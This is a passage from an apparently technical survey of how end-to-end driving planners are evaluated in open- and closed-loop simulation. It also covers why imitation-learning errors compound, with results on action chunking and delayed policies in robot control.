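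Most policies do respond to the new view. If the second model also steers back by 2 degrees for every metre of offset, like the controller in the earlier examples, its car settles a quarter of a metre left of the centre and stays in the lane. Closed-loop driving can therefore shrink errors as well as enlarge them, and an open-loop test shows neither effect. The average also doesn't account for when an error happens, so a 30-degree error counts the same in an empty car park as beside a cyclist.

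### Good scores without a camera

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues reported that a policy's error on recordings was only weakly correlated with how well it drove. Researchers still compared planners by the distance between planned and recorded paths, often on nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2025) cite the 2018 work as one reason to doubt such open-loop scores.

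A planner can do well on that measure by extrapolating the car's own motion. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s on an open road, a prediction of 20 metres ahead in two seconds is nearly always close to the recorded position. Zhai and colleagues (2023) and Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed that models that did this had an advantage on nuScenes error measures. One such model, AD-MLP, receives the car's speed, acceleration, past path and a navigation command, but no images.

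Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, retrained AD-MLP on extra simulated data and tested its driving in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images. AD-MLP scored 6.5 out of 100. Three planners that use cameras scored higher: UniAD scored 19.4, VAD 31.9 and LTF 46.7. AD-MLP had the best sub-score for avoiding collisions of all the planners compared, probably because it completed only 13% of its routes on average.

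*Driving on Memory* (2026) found much the same with newer models. In a short closed-loop test, versions of the planner DrivoR without cameras fell much further behind the ordinary DrivoR than they had in open loop. In open loop, each plan starts from the human driver's true speed and acceleration, which reveal much about what the driver will do next. In closed loop, the model loses this information after the first step, because the speed and acceleration then come from its own driving. Even so, a version without cameras scored 32.2 in HUGSIM against 36.4 for the version with them, so a closed-loop score doesn't prove that a model uses its cameras well either.

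nuPlan, the collection of recordings that several planners in earlier sections used, comes with both kinds of test. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found in 2023 that the two tests rank planners differently. Closed-loop rankings have their own bias, though. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that does well on nuPlan, generates several candidate paths and picks one with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own metric, according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). It also receives the exact positions of other road users.

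Lane changes are an extreme case. SimLingo's developers reported an open-loop lane-change rate of 83% for the model, which accepts written driving instructions. But SimLingo followed none of the written instructions to change lanes in the closed-loop tests of *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), which presents a competing model.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, found that agreement between the two kinds of score dropped sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the plans. They see two causes. The first is that the simulator's images may differ from the training images, a mismatch they could largely correct by adjusting the network's internal features. The second, which they consider more important, is that training treats each plan as if the car would follow it to the end and nobody else would react. In use, the car follows only the first part of each plan before the model plans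 again from the car's new position.

The path repair by Zhang and colleagues raised UniAD's score on those HUGSIM scenes from 27.8 to 37.3, although it moved UniAD's plans 3 centimetres further from the human path on average.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) designed NAVSIM as a compromise between cheap open-loop tests and expensive simulation. Its test set has about 12,000 moments from real drives. At each one the model receives up to 1.5 seconds of history and outputs eight positions over the next four seconds. A program then moves a simulated car along this plan while everyone else follows the recording. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula for the first version's score:

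$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is zero if the car causes a collision, and $DAC$ is zero if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure makes the whole score zero. The other terms measure progress along the route ($EP$), the time left before a possible collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). A plan with a progress value of 0.8 and full marks on every other term scores 0.92. With no progress, the same plan would still score 0.58.

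According to *SafeDrive* (2026), the second version adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and further aspects of comfort. It also requires a second plan, based on images that the developers rendered in advance from positions near where the human driver was four seconds later. This tests the model slightly off the recorded path, but every model gets the same images, so none has to deal with a view that results from its own plan.

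Leading models now score within a few points of the recorded human drives, whose average is 94.5 out of 100 on the second version.

### 269 ordinary turns

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether models with such scores can make a simple right-angle turn. They took 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators, all of which reconstruct real drives so that a program can render the view from positions the original car never occupied:

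| Simulator | Full benchmark | Other traffic | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM | 436 scenarios of up to 100 seconds | Scripted, with added vehicles in 81% of scenarios | 99 |
| AlpaSim | 433 clips of 20 seconds | Replays the recording | 57 |
| Odyssey | 100 city routes of up to 100 seconds | Replays the recording | 113 |

Scoring starts 20 metres before the junction and ends 5 metres past its exit. A model fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, takes the wrong exit, hardly turns, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. If something unrelated to turning ends the turn, such as another vehicle driving into the car, Gao and colleagues leave that turn out of the total. In HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts.

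They tested six released models and one of their own, a lane-keeping model from the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot that they had retrained partly on situations arising from its own driving. The table gives each model's NAVSIM v2 score and the percentage of turns it passed. An asterisk marks a model's home benchmark, one on which its developers had trained it or reported results.

| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
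|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54* |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66* | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54* | 41 | 51 |
| Retrained openpilot | 88.7 | 76* | 56 | 47 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The six released models passed 36% of the turns on average in closed loop. Four of them were also tested on 2,406 NAVSIM examples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees. Their plans succeeded in 86–95% of those examples, under a stricter rule that counts red lights. These four also averaged 36% in closed loop, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different models.

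Most of the models had difficulty mainly with turns. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the retrained model passed 33–56% of Odyssey's turns but 87–91% of its equally long stretches of straight road. UniAD and AutoVLA also had trouble on straight roads. Failed turns most often ended with the car leaving the road or hitting something beside it, and only about a tenth ended in collisions with other vehicles.

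The five models with a home benchmark passed 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two simulators. The gap was widest on AlpaSim, where the three models with a home advantage passed 54–76% and the other four at most 19%. Such a gap could arise even if developers didn't train on the test scenes. WA-JEPA and DrivoR had not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, but their developers may have picked the version of each model that scored best there. No released model passed more than 41% on Odyssey, which isn't a home benchmark for any of them.

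Models with the same overall benchmark score can differ in how well they handle turns. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage passes 51%.

### Why NAVSIM missed the problem

About half of NAVSIM's turning examples begin with the car already in the turn, and nearly every model continues the turn. The navigation command, which NAVSIM derives from what the driver did next, also gives the correct direction in 97% of the examples. Even a plan that misses the turn can score well. In one example, the human turned right by 50 degrees, while a version of garage without route information planned to go almost straight. That plan scored 0.95 because driving straight for four seconds kept the car on the road.

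A model trained on recordings can also learn to ignore the navigation command. When Gao and colleagues switched the command from left to right at T-junctions, the endpoint of WA-JEPA's planned path moved by less than one degree. In its training data, the images and the car's motion were almost always enough to predict which way the driver would go. They are not enough at a junction where the road also continues ahead, and there WA-JEPA often drove straight on.

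DrivoR responds to the command, but mainly at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, so the recordings mostly pair the command with turning at low speeds. In HUGSIM, DrivoR reached the junctions it missed at a median of 8.6 m/s. The researchers reran 110 missed turns and told the model that the car was travelling at 2 m/s. It then made 63 of the turns and drove past 33. The recordings had not tested for this fault or for the one in the other model.

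### Small errors inside the junction

The eight starts in HUGSIM allowed a comparison between failed and successful turns at the same place. Both outcomes occurred in 69% of the turns for AutoVLA and in 23–41% for the other models. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts were within 2 degrees of the heading of the successful ones, but two in five of these later failed. The failed and successful drives mostly diverged inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted and the model corrected it too little.

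Gao and colleagues tested whether the heading error was a cause by rotating the car at the entry to turns that a model normally passed. A rotation of 4 degrees towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the retrained openpilot model 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed none of 44 turns with that rotation, but 14 of 44 with a rotation towards the outside. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

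They then did the reverse on failed turns, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. The median correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. It fixed 7 of 10 turns for garage and 9 of 19 for the retrained model on AlpaSim, and 20 of 42 for three models on Odyssey. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed 0, 2 and 1 of these turns, respectively. Also correcting the car's sideways position did not improve the results further.

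These interventions are good evidence that a small heading error can determine whether a turn succeeds, but they can't be used to fix the problem on the road, where the car has no human path to compare with. They also don't identify a single mechanism. The interventions covered only three models, the harmful direction differed between them, and some failures may come from entering the junction too fast.

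Gao and colleagues list other limitations. The 99 HUGSIM turns are at only 22 places, so only 4 of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models there are statistically clear. Most models ran on at least one simulator through an adapter that the researchers wrote. Their own model had trained on drives that include 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes, though they found no measurable advantage from this. Much of its lead on Odyssey came from reaching junctions that the other models never reached. On the 46 turns that every model reached, it came fifth with 47% and garage led with 57%, although none of those differences was statistically clear. The human results come from replays of recorded drives, not from people driving in the simulator.

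Because the pass rule is lenient, a turn counted as a pass may still have been illegal. In one run per model on Odyssey, the models ran 32–59% of the red lights they encountered.

### Dangerous events

A model's performance on ordinary turns is weak evidence of how it will handle emergencies. NavSafe-∞, a closed-loop benchmark from 2026, has 280 safety-critical scenarios in 28 categories, drawn from real driving logs. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of the scenarios, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%. Higher open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. The rule-based planner may have done better partly because such planners often receive exact positions from the simulator instead of images.

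*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports NavSafe-∞ results for eight learned planners. DrivoR had the highest success rate, 50.7%, and DiffusionDrive the lowest, 21.0%. The paper's system checks a planner's plans against rules and, if all fail, has a general-purpose AI model choose a recovery manoeuvre. This raised the success rate of the planner SparseDriveV2 from 48.8% to 63.6%, but its comfort score fell from 93 to 76.

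A related test in CARLA shows why collisions alone aren't enough to judge a model. With only the rule check added, SparseDriveV2's collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but its success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because the car had no alternative once the check had rejected its plans. The full system, which also corrected the car's picture of the scene, succeeded on 83.4% of the routes with 0.145 collisions per route. A developer who looked only at collisions would have preferred the rule check alone, despite its lower success rate. An open-loop test can't show this trade-off because, as *WorkIng* (2026) points out, the recording fixes the car's progress.

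Open-loop quality is still useful. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes a method that learned to judge plans from open-loop quality alone. The method raised one planner's success rate on NavSafe-∞ from 29.4% to 31.1%. On AlpaSim, it increased progress and reduced departures from the road, but slightly increased collisions.

### What simulators get wrong

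A model may fail or succeed in a simulator because of flaws in the simulator. The images are an obvious possible cause, because a program has to fill in whatever the original cameras didn't record. Lin and colleagues found that three planners had very similar open-loop errors on real images and on HUGSIM's reconstructions of them. Gao and colleagues tested garage at 182 recorded positions and found 4 wrong plans with one kind of image and 5 with the other. But both checks used views from the recorded path, where rendering is easiest. When Lin and colleagues generated training data in the simulator, they discarded drives that strayed too far from that path, to avoid faulty images. The images may well be least reliable when the car is about to leave the road.

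Traffic is harder to simulate realistically. AlpaSim replays the other vehicles from the recording, so a car that drives more cautiously than the original driver often gets hit from behind. In a quarter of HUGSIM's scenarios, by contrast, a scripted vehicle tries to collide with the car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to added traffic, scores 0.88 in scenarios without such vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. A low HUGSIM score may therefore reflect poor reactions to a kind of attack that few drivers ever meet. Rules for ending a test can be just as artificial. AlpaSim's standard scoring stops counting once the car is outside a 4-metre corridor around the recorded route, even if it took a sensible detour.

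The controller, which turns a plan into steering and braking, also affects the result. Odyssey's controller follows roughly the first second of each plan, while AlpaSim's follows the part between one and two seconds ahead. When Gao and colleagues substituted an AlpaSim-style controller on 12 Odyssey turns that their model had driven cleanly, the model drove only 6 of them cleanly. The new controller corrected some turns that had gone wide, but it made the car cut corners on others. Shortening DrivoR's plans from four seconds to three, with no other change, raised its HUGSIM score by 0.037.

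HUGSIM's controller also had two bugs. It used a wrongly arranged reference heading, and it stopped its calculations after a fixed amount of real time, so the same drive could end differently on a busy computer. The researchers fixed both before testing.

None of this makes the open-loop results more reliable. In LaWanle, every model with a NAVSIM score did far worse in three simulators with different controllers and traffic. But a pass rate describes a model together with one simulator and one controller, so developers shouldn't read it as the rate to expect on a road.

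### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and to set the limits before seeing any results. After any change to the model, developers should start again from the first step, because retraining can damage skills the model already had.

1. **Recordings.** Measure the error on held-out drives, separately for each manoeuvre and with its sign, so that a constant pull to one side shows up. Compare the model with one that has no camera. Then change the navigation command or edit a hazard into the image. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) did the latter with seven planners, and even the best responded as the hazard required in only 21% of cases. Stop if the error leans to one side, if the camera brings no benefit, or if the plan ignores the change.
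2. **Single plans.** Score four-second plans from recorded positions for collisions and for leaving the road, as NAVSIM does. Stop if the plans often fail here, because these are the easiest positions the model will ever have.
3. **Ordinary driving in a closed loop.** Test straight roads, turns and lane changes separately, from several starts and with several training seeds, in drives much longer than one plan. Replay the human drive under the same rules. If the human drive fails, repair the test. If it passes and the model repeatedly fails, stop and work on the model.
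4. **Small disturbances.** Rotate the car by 2 and 4 degrees and shift it sideways, in both directions. Stop if errors of a size that the model makes by itself are enough to put the car off the road.
5. **Dangerous events.** Count collisions, unfinished routes and harsh braking separately. Stop if the model has collisions that a simple rule-based planner avoids with the same information, or if it avoids them only by refusing to move.
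6. **A second simulator and the real controller.** Use a simulator that played no part in development, and the controller that the vehicle will have. Stop if the pass rate drops sharply, and find out whether the model or the simulator is responsible before going on.
7. **A closed track.** Repeat the simulated manoeuvres in the real car, with a driver ready to take over. Stop if the car behaves differently from the simulation, even if it does nothing dangerous, because the passes in steps 3 to 6 are then no longer good evidence about this car.

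## Why small errors grow once the model is in control

Closed-loop tests reveal failures that tests on recorded data miss, because a policy's mistakes change what it observes next. A slight steering error takes the car to a position where the expert rarely was. The policy is less accurate there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this compounding error. The policy's own driving causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use. Depending on the assumptions, theory predicts anything from almost no growth in error to exponential growth.

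### The H²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the classic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The driving is judged over a horizon of $H$ successive decisions, each of which receives a penalty between 0 and 1. In situations the expert encounters, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per decision, averaged over the drive.

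Until the policy first differs from the expert, it is in the same situations as the expert would be, so $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance that it differs at least once in $H$ decisions is therefore at most $H\varepsilon$. After that, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and $\varepsilon$ gives no information about what happens there. In the worst case every remaining decision costs 1, and at most $H$ decisions remain. With $J$ as the expected total cost of a drive, $\hat\pi$ as the clone and $\pi^*$ as the expert,

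$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H\varepsilon \times H = J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon$$

At ten decisions a second, $H$ is 600 for one minute of driving. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the car would make an average of $H\varepsilon = 0.06$ errors per minute if someone put it back on the expert's path after each one. The bound, $H^2\varepsilon$, is 36.

The average reaches 36 wrong decisions per drive only if the car never recovers from an error and any drive that goes wrong does so at the first decision. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 600 decisions could come from a 6% chance of error at the first decision and none afterwards. In that case, 94% of drives are perfect and 6% are wrong from beginning to end, which averages 36 wrong decisions per drive. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) includes an example from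 the 2010 paper with exactly this total. If the car still never recovers but the chance of a first error is the same at every decision, the average is about 18, because first errors come halfway through the drive on average and affect only the decisions that remain.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

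The formula fits a system in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$, it gives 17 mistakes. Quadratic growth therefore does occur, but only when errors persist.

Most steering errors don't persist, because the driver can steer back. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost of a drive that the expert then finishes, the extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. If getting back to the lane centre takes two seconds, $u$ is about 20 and the bound is 1.2 instead of 36. However, $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy reaches, which recordings of the expert don't contain. DAgger collects those situations and has the expert label them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) add in *How to Guide Your Learner* that the assumption of easy recovery often fails in risk-sensitive settings. For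 example, a driver can't undo a lane change into a lorry.

The bound becomes useless for longer drives. An hour has 36,000 decisions, so with the same $\varepsilon$, $H^2\varepsilon$ is 129,600, which is more than the number of decisions. To guarantee less than one extra mistake per hour, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below one in 1.3 billion, and a human would need 36,000 hours of driving to make that many decisions.

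### When an error shrinks and when it grows

A steering angle is never exactly the expert's, so it is crude to count each decision as right or wrong. Let $e_t$ be the distance from the expert's path after $t$ decisions, and let each decision add a small new error $d$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d$$

The factor $a$ is the share of the existing error that remains after one decision. It depends on the vehicle and the policy together. Starting from zero, with $d$ at 1 mm, the error develops like this:

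| Factor $a$ | After 10 decisions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 cm | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.05 | 1.3 cm | 21 cm | 2.6 m |

With $a=0.9$, the error settles at $d/(1-a)$, or 1 cm, however long the drive lasts. With $a=1.05$, the car is only 21 cm off after five seconds but well into the next lane after ten. After one second the three cases are hard to tell apart, so a short simulation could easily miss the difference.

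An open-loop test gives a rough estimate of $d$ but can't measure $a$, because the recorded car never moves in response to the model. Reducing $d$ also helps much less than reducing $a$. If better training makes $d$ ten times smaller but leaves $a$ at 1.05, the car's error still reaches 2.6 metres, just under five seconds later than before.

Either the vehicle or the policy can make $a$ greater than 1. When a car reverses with a trailer, a small angle between the two grows unless the driver corrects it. If a policy steers back by more than twice the offset, the vehicle ends up farther off on the other side than it started, so even a vehicle that would have been stable on its own swings farther each time.

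### Judging whole drives with the log loss

The $H^2\varepsilon$ bound uses only the average error per decision. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a policy trained with the log loss can depend much less on the horizon. The log loss is the cross-entropy $-\log q_y$ from the discussion of loss functions, summed over each recorded drive. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that training with the log loss removes the effect of the horizon entirely in some settings.

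The main idea is easiest to see with an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose there are $N$ candidate policies, one of them identical to the expert, and $n$ independent recordings of whole drives. A candidate that gives zero probability to a recorded action has an infinite log loss, so training selects a policy that matches every recording. A policy that would differ from the expert at some point in a share $\rho$ of drives matches all $n$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\rho n}$. With $N$ candidates, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that passes has

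$$\rho \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 2,000 recorded drives and $\delta = 0.01$, the selected policy differs from the expert in at most 0.92% of drives. Its crash rate is therefore at most 0.92 percentage points above the expert's, regardless of $H$. If each decision can add a penalty of 1, the extra penalty over a minute is at most $600 \times 0.0092$, or about 5.5, and this bound grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $H^2$.

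The improvement comes from treating each whole drive as one example. One long recording tests a policy at thousands of successive decisions, and a single mismatch rules the policy out. Asking the expert for more labels may not help in this setting, because the clone rarely leaves the situations the expert encounters. A neural network has too many possible parameter settings to treat as a list of $N$ candidates, so the theory for networks needs another measure of their flexibility. It still assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy or one very close to it.

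### Continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for systems with continuous actions, such as steering angles. They assume a system in which disturbances die out exponentially, both when the expert controls it and when nobody does. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the situation. The learned policy is also smooth and uses only the current state, and its only randomness is noise with the same distribution in every state.

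Even under these favourable conditions, there are problems where a learner can make its error on the expert's data small, but any such policy has an error in use of at least a constant times

$$\min\bigl(1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; c\bigr)$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error on the expert's data that a good learner achieves with $n$ demonstrations. The limit $c$ is lower for policies that may change more abruptly. More demonstrations reduce $\epsilon_n$, but each further decision raises the growth factor by 5%, so it is about 130 over 100 decisions. The theorem holds however the learner trains the policy, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning.

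A simplified version of the argument uses two possible vehicles with opposite steering. The offset $x$ follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$ in one and $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t - u_t$ in the other, where $u_t$ is the action. The first expert steers by $-0.5x$ and the second by $0.5x$, so each reduces the offset to 40% of its previous value at every step. If a policy copies the wrong expert, the offset instead grows by a factor of 1.4 per step, from 1 mm to 84 cm in 20 steps. When the experts never leave $x=0$, their recordings are identical and a learner can't tell which vehicle it has. Doing nothing would be safe here, because the offset shrinks by itself. In the full construction, the learner must act elsewhere in the demonstrations to imitate the expert, and no smooth policy can do that and also stay safe for both vehicles.

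Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system. An ordinary network trained on squared error had large compounding errors. A diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. A controller that did nothing had larger errors at first, but they didn't build up, so it eventually beat every learned policy.

Their result doesn't contradict the log-loss result because the two rely on different kinds of training accuracy. The log-loss argument applies only if the clone usually takes exactly the expert's action, which is possible when the choice is between "stop" and "go". But a model that steers 2.001 degrees when the expert steers 2 has not matched the expert exactly, so by that standard even a very good steering model is wrong at every decision. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function from $n$ exact samples. The learner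 can reduce the average error to about $1/n$, but its answer still differs from the true one with probability 1.

Dividing the angles into bins makes exact agreement possible again, but the difference between the true angle and the centre of its bin remains. That difference acts like $d$ in the recursion above, and its effect grows if $a$ exceeds 1.

### Which assumptions a car meets

Driving involves both discrete and continuous decisions. Whether to stop at a junction and which lane to take are discrete choices, and the log-loss result is a reasonable guide to them if the recordings are varied enough. Steering and braking are continuous, and a planner trained on squared error usually outputs a single path that changes smoothly with its input, which is closer to the policies in the pessimistic result. Human steering varies from one occasion to the next, so a model could instead aim to match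 the distribution of angles.

The assumption that the network can represent the expert is doubtful when the expert is a human driver. Human drivers remember a cyclist who is now hidden behind a van, and they know where they intend to turn. A network of any size that receives only the latest image can't reproduce decisions based on such information.

An ordinary car in its lane is also only partly stable. If it travels at 10 m/s with its wheels straight and its heading 1 degree off, it moves another 17 cm away from the lane centre every second. This deviation doesn't grow exponentially, but it doesn't die out either, so the car fails the stability condition. For systems that are unstable on their own, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from recordings of the expert has exponential error in the worst case.

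Unlike the learner in these theorems, developers know fairly well how their car responds to steering. If the dynamics are known, a developer can restrict training to policies that keep the vehicle stable. The error in use is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The constant is at least $2/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ has the same role as $a$ in the recursion, so it is 20 or more for $\rho = 0.9$. A developer can check stability for a lane-keeping controller that receives a measured offset, but this is much harder for a network that receives camera images and shares the road with other drivers.

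Varied recordings can also help. If the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert keeps the vehicle stable, plain behavior cloning avoids serious compounding even where the vehicle would be unstable without control. In the two-vehicle example, a few recordings that start at $x=0.5$ would show which way to steer, but a careful driver on a motorway provides almost no recordings of this kind. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a remedy in which noise disturbs some of the expert's drives. The expert's responses then show how to correct the errors that would otherwise grow fastest, which a perfect drive may never show. Pomerleau's shifted images and ChauffeurNet's altered paths had the same purpose.

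### Committing to several actions at once

Another remedy is action chunking, in which a policy predicts a sequence of $k$ actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before taking another observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly all large robot policies trained since 2023 work this way.

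The traditional explanation for why chunking helps is that the policy has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes. With chunks of ten actions, a one-minute drive needs 60 predictions instead of 600. If a whole chunk had the same 0.0001 error probability as a single action, the chance of any error would fall from 6% to 0.6%, and the worst-case cost from 36 to 3.6. But a chunk contains ten actions that could be wrong, and if that makes its error probability ten times as high, the benefit disappears. Chunking helps in this way only if the policy can predict later actions nearly as well as the next one.

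Zhang and colleagues show that sufficiently long action chunks guarantee stable behavior, provided the system is stable without feedback. In such a system, earlier errors die out on their own while the policy executes a chunk without new observations. A car's heading error doesn't die out without feedback, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to steering.

Lazzati and colleagues found that the same theoretical benefit doesn't require chunks. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from $k$ steps earlier. For smooth, deterministic systems, they show that a policy using the current observation can have an error that grows as $2^H\varepsilon$. Both chunking and delay reduce the bound to the order of

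$$(k+1)^{H/k}\,\varepsilon$$

With $k=10$, the growth per decision falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.27. This factor is still far too large to predict anything about a real robot over 600 decisions, but the comparison explains why errors grow more slowly. An older observation comes from a time when the policy had made fewer mistakes, so it is closer to the training data. In systems where each action directly sets the next position, the growth is much slower, about $H^2$ without chunking and $H^2/k$ with it. Such systems may be a better model for planners that output positions for a controller to follow.

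### What the 2026 experiments found

Besides limiting compounding error, chunking helps a policy imitate human demonstrators, who often act on more than the current observation, for example by pausing before the next movement. Researchers call such behavior non-Markovian. Lazzati and colleagues describe a drawer-opening task in which the person controlling the robot arm stops at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that uses only the current image makes its largest errors there.

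A driver who stops at a stop sign for two seconds creates the same problem. At ten decisions a second, the driver waits through 19 nearly identical images and moves off at the 20th. A policy that sees only the current image can at best learn a 5% chance of moving off at each decision. It will sometimes leave immediately, and about one time in eight it will still be waiting after four seconds. If trained with squared error, it would output a twentieth of the driver's acceleration at every decision and creep over the line. A policy that plans 20 actions as the car comes to a stop can include both the wait and the departure. A policy that also sees the image from two seconds ago can use it to time the departure.

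Lazzati and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated and real robot arms. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies predicted the demonstrator's action most accurately from an observation ten steps old. The table shows success rates in percent for some simulated tasks, with the best chunk length or delay for each. The last column shows results for a chunking policy that draws a random delay at every step and executes only the action that its prediction from that many steps earlier gives for the current step.

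| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay beat chunking even though it chose a new action at every step, so making fewer decisions can't be essential there. On the Robomimic tasks, the delay recovered only part of chunking's gain. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to what they call implicit ensembling. A chunking policy learns to predict the same action from observations of different ages. Using these predictions in turn has an effect like combining several models, whose individual mistakes partly cancel. The random delay also uses predictions from observations of different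 ages, but it doesn't execute chunks. It comes close to chunking, though on Tool Hang the remaining gap of 3.4 points is larger than the statistical uncertainty. An explicit ensemble of delayed policies did better than chunking in many of the study's tests.

Pauses and similar habits don't fully explain why chunking helps either. Across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how non-Markovian the demonstrations were and how much chunking helped. Chunking helped a lot on some tasks even though the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions well, which suggests that compounding error still plays a part.

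Park and Levine could rule out a shortage of data as the cause of failure, because their program generated new demonstrations throughout training. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely on two simulated tasks, while policies that executed 25 actions at a time, a method called chunking, did well. A randomly delayed policy also did well, though not as well as chunking. Park and Levine interpret its success as a sign that compounding errors may not fully explain the gap, since this policy still makes a new decision at every step. That inference is weak if delay itself reduces compounding, as the theorem by Lazzati and colleagues implies.

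In their other, more convincing test, Park and Levine had the demonstration program make a fresh random plan at every step, so its actions no longer depended on earlier ones. The advantage of chunking shrank but didn't disappear, so both causes probably contribute.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the demonstrator's memory in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained policies that saw two recent frames and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of these the robot executed before taking a new observation. With demonstrators that used only the current state, success generally fell as the robot executed more actions, and executing one at a time was best. On a furniture-assembly task, adding corrections for the policy's own mistakes changed the best number of actions to execute much less than changing the demonstrator did. When the policy received a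 long enough history, executing several actions no longer helped.

These findings conflict with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped on Tool Hang with a demonstrator that used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the policy trained on its demonstrations had too little data, or that keeping only successful demonstrations distorted the data, because the demonstrator failed about 30% of the time. Park and Levine found that giving a policy more history could make it perform worse, even with unlimited data and a lower loss. Zeng and colleagues used a network designed to use long histories better, which may explain part of the difference. It is not yet clear whether a longer memory can reliably replace chunking, and none of these experiments involved driving.

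### What a late reaction costs on the road

A robot arm can often finish a half-second movement without a new observation because the objects on the table stay where they are. Zeng and colleagues report that leading robot policies act for as long as 0.5 to 1 second between observations. A car at 100 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in that time.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps out 20 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². If it detects the child and brakes after 0.1 seconds, it stops with about 6.5 metres to spare. If it has just begun a one-second chunk and completes it before braking, it starts braking about 6 metres from the child and hits them at 35 km/h. With chunks, the delay depends on when the child appears and averages about half the chunk's length. A policy with a fixed one-second delay would be one second late every time, so the method that did best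 on Libero-90 would be a particularly bad choice here.

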